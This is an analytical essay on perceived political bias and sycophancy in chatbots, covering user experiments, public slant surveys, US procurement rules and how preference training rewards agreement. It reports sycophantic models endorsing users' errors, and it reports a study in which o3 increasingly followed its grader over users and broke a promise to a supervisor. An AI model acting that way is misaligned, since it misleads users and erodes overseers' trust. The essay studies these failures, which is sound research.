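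People might rate an agreeable chatbot as fair because they like its agreement, or because they haven't noticed that it agrees with everything they say. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this using a task with right and wrong answers. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to find the four errors planted in each of two programs. Each student worked with two chatbots, one that endorsed the student's mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. The researchers intended the chatbots to behave alike when the student had no mistaken ideas.

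Students performed significantly worse at the task with the agreeable chatbot. In 47% of the interactions that involved a misconception, they relied too heavily on its unhelpful advice, compared with 3% for the correcting chatbot. Yet 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two chatbots. They also rated them as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings. The students' failure to notice is still striking, because they had used both chatbots, whereas most users see only one. They may have failed to notice because a student can't recognise that a chatbot has endorsed a mistake without first knowing that it is a mistake. Those who most needed a correction were the least able to see that it was missing, as in the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used.

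People notice agreement more readily when they have stated an opinion and the chatbot takes a position on it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that they knew represented either Democrats or Republicans. It came from their own party or the opposing one, and it either agreed or disagreed with them. Afterwards, 73% of the 1,983 participants correctly reported whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views. Across the four conditions, the share ranged from 54%, little better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, to 97%.

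People who notice that a chatbot agrees with them may also still miss its slant. Ruth might report accurately that a chatbot agreed with her about gun laws and still consider it unbiased. To suspect a problem, she would have to realise that it would have agreed with Carl too, and one conversation gives her no evidence of that.

Experiments with writing assistants come closer to the design of the Beirut study, because the system's slant doesn't depend on the user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, who led the headline experiment described earlier, and other colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave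 in a later survey. People who shared its slant often failed to notice it, while those who disagreed with it noticed more readily.

This design avoids two problems with the chatbot conversations. Supporters and opponents saw text with the same slant, so differences in content can't easily explain why one group noticed it more. The assistant only suggested ways to continue a sentence and didn't directly praise or contradict anyone, so resentment at a blunt reply is also an unlikely explanation. The result is a relative hostile media effect for AI-generated text.

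### Perceived bias, trust and liking

Researchers often cite these experiments together as evidence that people mistake agreement for fairness, but few of them measured that judgement.

| Study | Judgement closest to perceived bias | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | How biased the chatbot was | Enjoyment |
| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models* | Whether the assistant's suggestions were slanted | None discussed here |
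| Cheng and colleagues | How objective the adviser was (study 2b), and volunteered comments | Quality, trust, willingness to return |
| Naveed and Fain | Whether the chatbot considered several perspectives fairly | Respect, trust, satisfaction |
| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | Whether the chatbot mostly agreed or disagreed | How accurately it represented its party |
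| Bo and colleagues | Whether the two chatbots differed | Helpfulness, reliability, enjoyment |
| Sun and Wang | None | Authenticity, trust |

The direct evidence comes from Rathje and colleagues and from the writing-assistant experiment, because both teams asked about bias or slant and compared people the system supported with people it opposed. Cheng and colleagues asked about objectivity, but used the answers mainly to explain who was most affected by an affirming reply. The main differences Naveed and Fain report are in respect, satisfaction and trust.

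How much people trust or like a source doesn't show how biased they think it is. People can trust a source they know is on their side, as many of Goldman and Mutz's newspaper readers may have done, and they can dislike talking to a chatbot they consider fair.

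## Surveys and public checks of political bias in AI

In most of the chatbot experiments, the researchers set the slant themselves. The slant of a model on the market isn't known in advance, and one way to assess it is to ask the public. Andrew Hall, whose survey supplied the earlier death penalty example, did so with the political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that developers should base a model's default political stance on how Americans perceive slant. But if people's own views affect what they perceive as slanted, the public may be a poor judge.

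### What Americans see in chatbot answers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on topics such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which models had written them. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

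On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, followed by those of xAI, although xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had publicly attacked left-wing bias in AI. Google's models were rated the least slanted, with an average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

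The researchers ran the survey again in late summer 2025. This time respondents rated xAI's Grok furthest left, and Google's Gemini was the only major model they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats and independents, but even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models.

### Slant in the text or in the reader

The agreement between the parties suggests that the ratings reflect something in the answers themselves. If people called an answer biased only because it differed from their own views, Democrats should have found left-leaning answers fair. The gap between the parties suggests that the ratings also depend on the rater's politics, as in the relative hostile media effect.

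The formula from the news experiments, *perceived slant = s − k·r*, helps to separate a model's slant from the effect of raters' own views. If left counts as positive, Democrats might give a model an average rating of +1 and Republicans might give it +5. If the two parties are equally far from the centre and their views affect their ratings equally, the true slant is +3. If only Republicans' views affect their ratings, it is +1, and if only Democrats' views do, it is +5. The size of the slant is uncertain, but the model leans left in all three cases.

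People tend to judge AI systems that agree with them as unbiased, so Democrats underestimate a left slant and Republicans overestimate it. If both parties place a model on the left, as they did for three of the five models in the later survey, it probably does lean left. When Democrats call a model neutral and Republicans call it left-leaning, we can't tell from the ratings alone which group is right.

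This reasoning fails if something pushes both parties' ratings in the same direction. Respondents didn't know which model had written an answer, but many may have heard that AI in general is left-wing. People in both parties may also treat current law as neutral, so an answer that favours change would seem to lean towards the party that wants it.

Comparisons between models are less sensitive to raters' politics. If Ruth rates two answers, her position shifts both ratings by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference:

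*(s₁ − k·r) − (s₂ − k·r) = s₁ − s₂*

Carl would find the same difference. Surveys are therefore more reliable for ranking models than for finding the neutral point. For the same reason, we should be cautious about the finding that the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Suppose the scores were 4 and 1. If the true neutral point were half a point further left, the scores would become 3.5 and 0.5, and OpenAI's slant would be seven times Google's, although the difference would still be 3 points.

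Experiments using chatbots with a known political slant suggest that people can often detect its direction. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers designed chatbots to lean left or right, and most participants correctly perceived the direction. Participants also placed a chatbot closer to their own politics when it shared their leaning, though ratings of like-minded and opposed chatbots overlapped considerably.

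A measure that doesn't use human raters also places the models on the left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) told models to pretend to be US voters and answer 46 questions from a national survey, on issues such as abortion, immigration and policing. Every model scored on the Democratic side. The models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges instead of voters.

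By this measure, xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average, but Hall's respondents rated Grok as the furthest left. Both results could be right, because answering a survey in the role of a voter is a different task from answering a user's question, and the studies may have tested different versions of Grok. A model may not have a single slant that appears under every method.

The instructions given with a question can also change the result. *Does ChatGPT Really Have a Strong Left Wing Bias?* describes a retest of a Washington Post audit that checked whether ChatGPT gave arguments from both sides. The audit limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Without the limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. Without the other instructions as well, such as one to write at a ninth-grade level, it fell to 34%.

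### Do people prefer neutral answers?

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested models they had instructed to be neutral. The answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". Respondents saw less slant in them, trusted them more and rated their quality higher. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

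The answers may have seemed less slanted because they were more balanced, or because they sounded more cautious. In Harrison's example, a Google model gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty, which made its answer more balanced. But a model could add "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided answer, and ratings of overall slant might improve similarly. A developer that trained a model to lower its perceived slant would need to check whether the answers had become more balanced or just sounded more cautious.

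In the later survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality. Partisans rated answers that favoured their own side higher than other respondents did, but still below unslanted ones. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral rather than sycophantic answers to political questions.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people preferred agreeable chatbots. But in those experiments the chatbots responded to participants' own opinions or conduct, while Hall's respondents read answers to general questions. The conclusion also depends on who judged which answers were unslanted. If the researchers relied on each respondent's own judgement, the answers that Ruth calls unslanted will lean slightly towards gun control, and she may like them partly because they agree with her. If they averaged judgements across both parties,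 the result is better evidence that people want balance.

### When the facts favour one side

Most of the survey's topics involve trade-offs between values, which facts alone can't resolve, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. For these reasons, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that respondents were mistaking accurate information for political slant. They caution that perceived slant is only one of several standards for judging a model. Hall told Harrison that an answer that simply states facts might seem biased, and that the researchers planned to test questions on which the facts are clear.

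Many people hold mistaken beliefs on politically relevant factual questions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,414 Americans about six economic claims that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Ninety-three percent of respondents moderately or strongly agreed with at least one claim.

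If raters treat their own beliefs as neutral, an accurate answer to a question that many people get wrong will seem slanted to many of them. A developer that adjusted the model until the complaints stopped would make it less accurate. This could happen even if Democrats and Republicans agreed, because they can share a mistaken belief.

### Changing perceived bias without changing the model

DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested whether warnings about bias would change how people saw ChatGPT and how much it persuaded them. Their experiment included 2,144 people who held at least one of the mistaken beliefs. Each person discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

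Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw only a waiting screen. Another read a general warning that AI systems may be biased, which mentioned no political side. A third read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning as the third, plus facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

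The researchers used only true facts about Altman, chosen to worry each side. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0–4) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen | 1.20 | – |
| Partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% |
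| Partisan warning with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning made almost no difference. Among participants who saw only the waiting screen, 34.4% gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger partisan warning. The partisan-warning group wrote more than the waiting-screen group and argued more with the chatbot, so they were not simply ignoring it.

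Both partisan warnings made Democrats and Republicans more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so, but after either partisan warning the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Every group used the same model, and the two versions of the warning described opposite biases, so they can't both have made people's view of ChatGPT more accurate, even though it can be reasonable to distrust a source after learning that its training data leans one way. Some participants may only have repeated what they had just read when the researchers asked about bias, but ChatGPT was less persuasive after the warning, which suggests that many took it seriously.

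Complaints about a model may rise after a politician attacks it, even if its developer has changed nothing. Surveys that hide the model's name, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's did, offer some protection against this, unlike surveys that ask people whether ChatGPT is biased.

### Noticing racial skew in training data

Political opponents often disagree about what a fair answer is, but with some other kinds of bias, researchers can build in an obvious fault and see who notices it. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* reports three online experiments in which a total of 769 people judged a prototype AI system for recognising emotions in faces. Penn State describes training data in which every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black. Most participants did not notice the bias unless they belonged to the group that the data portrayed negatively, and Black participants perceived more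 bias.

As in the political studies, the people a bias disadvantaged were more likely to see it. Here they were certainly right, because the researchers had created the bias. An auditor who dismisses complaints because they come from people with a stake in the matter could therefore miss real faults.

Averaging can also hide such faults. Suppose 10 people on a panel of 100 belong to the affected group, and six of them notice a skew, compared with nine of the other 90. Only 15% of the panel would report a problem, even though most of the affected group noticed it. An auditor should therefore look at each group's ratings separately.

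*Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people in which signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, were associated with higher expectations of fairness and greater trust. Inviting users to give feedback was also associated with greater trust. A company might therefore gain trust by inviting complaints, whether or not it acted on them.

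### US federal rules

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". *Truth-seeking* means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means that a model must be nonpartisan and that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

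According to Brookings' *Is the Politicization of Generative AI Inevitable?*, the order defines ideological bias broadly, including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People who disagree about whether systemic racism is an established fact or an ideological claim could apply this definition to the same answer and reach opposite verdicts.

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described his memo as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias. The memo itself requires less. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request four things from every vendor:

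- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, system or data;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

An agency may request the results of bias tests, such as paired-prompt tests, if it decides it needs information beyond the minimum. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to create a process for their own users to report violations. The minimum standard therefore requires a channel for complaints but not a measurement of bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

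The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that requires vendors to test for ideological bias, using paired prompts where feasible. Vendors must also have a process for handling users' reports of biased output, and the department can withhold payment if a vendor fails to correct a violation.

The department's clause also defines neutrality differently from the executive order. It prohibits a model from systematically favouring any viewpoint by default, while the order's rule for developers covers what they intentionally build in. Ratings from the public could help show that a model favours a viewpoint, but they are weak evidence of what its developer intended.

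The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, has moved away from the language of neutrality. In August 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC and three other groups objected to the GSA's draft contract terms (EPIC, 2026). They argued that the draft did not define neutrality or explain how to measure it, which left officials wide discretion to decide which models complied.

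The final terms drop most references to the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

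*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives October 19, 2026 as the terms' effective date, with formal rulemaking to follow. The GSA's change did not repeal the executive order, and Vought's memo remains in effect until December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

### Interpreting complaints and average ratings

People who report bias may mean different things by it. In *Your Survey is Biased*, Mayer (2019) surveyed 300 local officials and government staff in Colorado and Utah about energy and economic issues, then asked whether the survey itself was biased. About 36% said that it definitely or probably was. Of the 68 people who explained their answer, 17% described a political bias, such as the influence of left-wing universities, and 7% thought the survey favoured fossil fuel interests. But 40% objected that the answer options did not let them express their views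 fully.

Some complaints about chatbots may come from users who dislike a refusal or an overly short answer. The total number of complaints therefore doesn't show how many are about political slant, and someone has to read them to find out.

The number of complaints also depends on which slants people notice. Suppose Ruth and Carl each use three chatbots. On gun control, Ruth is at +8 and Carl is at −8, and both have a pull of 0.25. Each complains whenever an answer seems to lean at least 2 points in either direction.

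| Chatbot | Slant of its answers to Ruth / Carl | Slant that Ruth / Carl perceive | Average rating | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 / 0 | −2 / +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leans towards gun control | +2 / +2 | 0 / +4 | +2 | 1 |
| Leans towards each user | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balanced chatbot receives the most complaints, and the sycophantic one receives none even though both of its answers are slanted. The average rating correctly shows which chatbot leans towards gun control, but it can't distinguish the balanced chatbot from the sycophantic one.

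Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reduced this problem by showing answers to the same general questions to people in both parties. Their scores therefore measure how a model answers someone whose politics it doesn't know. Fu and colleagues found that replies became more one-sided when a prompt revealed the user's views, so a model could score well in such a survey and still lean towards each user's views. Hall suggests studying personalised answers in future work.

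An average from a representative survey shows how far the public thinks a model leans. Harrison reports that Hall hopes companies will use such ratings to adjust their models as political norms change. This may be a reasonable way to choose a default on questions of value, but it makes current public opinion part of the standard. If public opinion moved to the right, the same answer would probably seem more left-wing.

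Complaints are more useful for finding answers to check than for measuring how biased a system is. An auditor could show a reported answer to people on both political sides, without naming the model, and see whether they agree on which way it leans. The auditor would also need to check a random sample of answers that nobody had reported, including some from conversations that users rated highly.

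## Preference data and user ratings: how the error enters training

An auditor who suspects that raters' politics affected a bias score can compare the ratings from each party. Standard training software doesn't make this comparison, because it combines everyone's choices between replies into a single scoring rule.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes as a common way of modelling preferences. Every reply has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

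*P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)*

Here σ is the logistic function, *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)*, which converts any number into a probability. A response has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1 and 95% if it leads by 3. Training a reward model adjusts the scores to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible under this formula.

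The formula gives each reply one score for all raters, so it leaves out whether the reply agrees with the person judging it. We can add a term for that:

*P(A preferred to B) = σ(quality of A − quality of B + agreement)*

Agreement is positive if A is closer than B to the rater's view, and negative if it is further away. Suppose A is slanted towards gun control and B is balanced. The slant makes A worse by 0.5, and agreement adds 1 for Ruth and subtracts 1 for Carl. If neither of them cared about agreement, each would choose the slanted reply 38% of the time. With the agreement term, Ruth chooses it 62% of the time, because σ(−0.5 + 1) = σ(0.5), and Carl chooses it 18% of the time, because σ(−0.5 − 1) = σ(−1.5).

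The reward model receives only the pool's combined choices. A pool split evenly between people like Ruth and people like Carl chooses the slanted reply 40% of the time, so the balanced reply gets the higher score. The balanced reply would also score higher than one slanted against gun control, so training on this pool pushes the chatbot towards balance whichever way it leans. A pool of ninety people like Ruth and ten like Carl chooses the slanted reply 58% of the time. The slanted reply gets the higher score once people like Ruth make up more than about 72% of the pool.

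### Why a balanced pool cannot remove sycophancy

If the chatbot infers each user's view from the prompt and always leans that way, Ruth gets a reply slanted towards gun control and Carl gets one slanted against it. Each prefers the slanted reply to a balanced one 62% of the time. The mix of raters no longer matters, because if every rater chooses the slanted reply 62% of the time, so does the group as a whole.

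A balanced pool of raters can therefore remove a fixed slant but not sycophancy. When every user gets the same slanted reply, Carl's low rating offsets Ruth's high one. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with each user, so Carl never sees the reply he would have rated low, and his ratings can't offset Ruth's.

The last stage of training can magnify even a small preference, such as a win rate of 62%. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e* raised to the power *β·score*, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number *β* sets how strongly training favours high scores. The table applies this formula, with *β* set to 5, to a chatbot that starts by giving the slanted reply 20% of the time and the balanced one 80%.

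| Raters and replies | Slanted reply wins | Its lead in score | Share of slanted replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slant, evenly split pool | 40% | −0.40 | 3% |
| Fixed slant, pool split 90 to 10 | 58% | +0.32 | 55% |
| Slant towards each rater, any pool | 62% | +0.50 | 75% |

The sycophantic case depends on people rating replies to their own prompts, as users do with the thumbs-up button. If a developer instead showed Ruth's conversation to an evenly split pool of outside annotators, they would prefer the reply that leans her way only 40% of the time, the same rate as for a fixed slant, unless they tried to judge as she would.

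The appeal of agreement also has to outweigh any loss in quality. If a user insists that 18 − 12 = 5, a reply that agrees might be worse by 3 points instead of 0.5, and would then win only 12% of the time. Sycophantic replies should win most often where raters see little wrong with them, as on political questions whose answers they can't check.

### Asking raters about bias

A developer might try to fix this by asking annotators which reply is less biased instead of which is better. This may not help. In the earlier example, Ruth sees a reply at +2 as fair and a balanced reply as leaning 2 points against gun control, so if she answers the new question honestly, she will choose the slanted reply.

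An evenly split pool does not fully solve this either. Suppose Ruth and Carl each report how many points of bias they see, and the developer adds up their reports. For a balanced reply, each reports 2, for a total of 4. For a reply at +1, Ruth reports 1 and Carl reports 3, so the total is still 4, as it is for every slant from −2 to +2. But if the chatbot gives Ruth a reply at +2 and Carl one at −2, the total falls to zero. A chatbot trained to minimise reported bias would therefore learn to slant its replies toward each user's views.

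Ratings from the new question may even contain less useful information, because a reply's clarity and accuracy no longer affect the rating and so can't outweigh raters' preference for replies that agree with them.

### Agreement in existing preference data

The numbers for Ruth and Carl are invented, so estimating the size of the agreement term requires real data. To show that agreement itself wins votes, a researcher must change whether a reply agrees while keeping the rest of it the same. Some of the chatbot experiments came close to this by randomly assigning people to agreeable or disagreeable replies, and people rated the agreeable ones higher. Studies of existing preference data can show only that agreeable replies tend to win, because those replies may also differ in other ways.

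In the best-known study of this kind, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from the AI company Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when the others were equal.

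Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of winning, though not always the best. Truthful replies also won more often. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the researchers had held back, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a rise from 50% to 56% is a lead of 0.24, about a quarter of the agreement term in Ruth's example. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, that lead would still raise a reply's share from 20% to about 45%.

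This regression shows only a correlation. Even though it controls for the other 22 features as GPT-4 judged them, annotators may have responded to something else that agreeable replies had in common. It also measures agreement with the user in the conversation, not with the annotators' own politics.

Sharma and colleagues then tested what happens when a reward model selects replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored highest. Selecting replies this way reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. The same reward model selected less sycophantic replies when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before scoring it. However, two kinds of sycophancy increased during the actual training of Claude 2. The reward model therefore did not consistently favour sycophantic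 replies, but it did less to reduce sycophancy than it could have.

A further test used prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

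The crowd workers were not the people who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Some may have chosen the false reply because it convinced them, not because they wanted their own views confirmed. The researchers had also picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each false reply, so these replies were probably much more persuasive than most. The test is better evidence that non-experts can miss a polished error than that they reward agreement.

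The 2023 regression did not separate cases in which the user was right from the rest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in three datasets. The first was the Anthropic data, for which crowd workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. The second was Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models. The third was Community Alignment, which had annotators from five countries. An AI grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It matched human judges about 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate.

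| Dataset | More agreeable reply won | Replies equally agreeable | Less agreeable reply won | Wins for the more agreeable reply, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and much of it appeared where users were right. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in the Anthropic data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. This weakens the idea that annotators simply like flattery. But a reward model may still learn from these cases to score agreement highly even when users are wrong.

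The datasets differed most when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In these cases, agreeable replies won by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data, but lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The large margin in Chatbot Arena fits the worked example, because its voters are the users themselves. However, the three datasets contain different prompts, replies and instructions, so the margins aren't directly comparable. The two replies in an Arena pair also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable model may have been better in other respects.

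### Ratings from users

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the main public case of a widely used chatbot being trained on user votes. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. According to OpenAI, the signals' relative weights shape how the model behaves. The update's changes, including the new signal from users' votes, seem to have weakened the main reward signal.

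Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a sycophantic reply 1 point below a balanced one, and users' votes score it 0.5 points above. The sycophantic reply gets the higher combined score only if the votes carry more than two-thirds of the total weight. If other changes to training halve the main signal's penalty, that threshold falls to one-half. The same votes, at the same weight, could then put the sycophantic reply ahead, even though users' preferences had not changed.

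OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account adds that thumbs-down votes are often useful because they usually mean something went wrong. It also says that the chatbot's memory of past conversations worsened sycophancy in some cases. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the votes, so how much the votes contributed is unknown.

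OpenAI's pre-release checks also included no test for sycophancy. The favourable trial with users was a poor substitute, because it relied on the same kind of judgement that went into training. If users approve of agreement, measuring their approval can't detect a model that agrees too much.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger number of conversations: more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI classifier looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In some of the conversations it found, Claude had confirmed stories of persecution, called a user's partner "toxic", or written whole messages for users to send to people close to them.

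All three kinds of conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the overall average. In the few conversations with signs that the harm had happened, ratings were still above average where users had adopted false beliefs. They were far below average where the chatbot had distorted users' actions or value judgements, and many of these users expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

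The contrast suggests that users rate a harmful conversation badly once they recognise the harm. Someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to give the conversation a thumbs-down, just as Ruth has no reason to mark down a reply that looks fair to her. However, part of the contrast comes from the method, because the classifier often found distorted actions by looking for regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly.

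These votes can't show that agreement caused the approval. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who choose to vote may differ from those who don't. The study also measured harmful influence rather than sycophancy, though the two overlap.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model for Claude favoured the same kinds of replies as the users did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies of these kinds, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen replies were harmful in these ways about as often as randomly selected ones would have been. This reward model, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore favoured the harmful kinds less than the users' raw votes did. A developer can collect votes without reproducing the preferences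 in them, although this reward model did little to screen out the harmful replies either.

### Learning to follow the grader

Training on ratings may also teach a model to predict what its grader wants and provide it. Such a model would agree with a rater whenever it predicted that the rater would like agreement, even on topics the preference data never covered. This is hard to detect because the model will behave just as its developers intend whenever the grader approves of the intended behaviour.

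*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is following its grader or its users. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader of computer code rewarded one of two coding styles that worked equally well, and users preferred the other. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy wrote in the style that its own documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader and not the users.

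The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had deliberately trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which followed the grader slightly more than users in three of the four sets of tasks.

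The researchers then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferences more strongly when these conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with an invented EU law. The results changed much less between versions when the conflict did not involve the grader.

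In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two copies differed only in the documents, so the gap between them shows that the model's beliefs about its grader affected what it did. The growth of that gap is weaker evidence about training in general, since it comes from a single run. The researchers looked for other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that fitted well.

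The grader in this study was an automatic program that scored code, so the study doesn't show that chatbots learn to side with the political views of human raters. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The study does show that training can make a model more responsive to its grader. A chatbot with the same tendency in conversation could give balanced replies in a test that seemed to reward balance, and agreeable replies to users whose votes seemed to count.

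### Sycophancy without a biased rater

Sycophancy also has sources other than human preferences. Sharma and colleagues noted in 2023 that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its training on rewards began, so its earlier training on text and on examples of good replies had probably contributed. Developers also use AI judges in place of annotators, and the instructions given to these judges can accidentally reward agreement.

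Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked a Claude model to write marking instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The judge's instructions for supportiveness were to reward replies that "validate their views", meaning the user's. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with judges that emphasised either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies and the second in 36.9%.

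The difference appeared for all 20 values, and the instructions caused it, since nothing else varied. But the effect was small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the results went in both directions.

Information about the user can also increase sycophancy after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. No rater was involved at this stage, but earlier training on human preferences may be one reason the models adapt to a profile.

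### Raters' politics and the models' political lean

Most tests place chatbots left of centre. If most annotators lean left, that would explain the result, as in the example of the ninety Ruths and ten Carls. Testing this requires knowing the raters' politics and training a separate model on each group's judgements.

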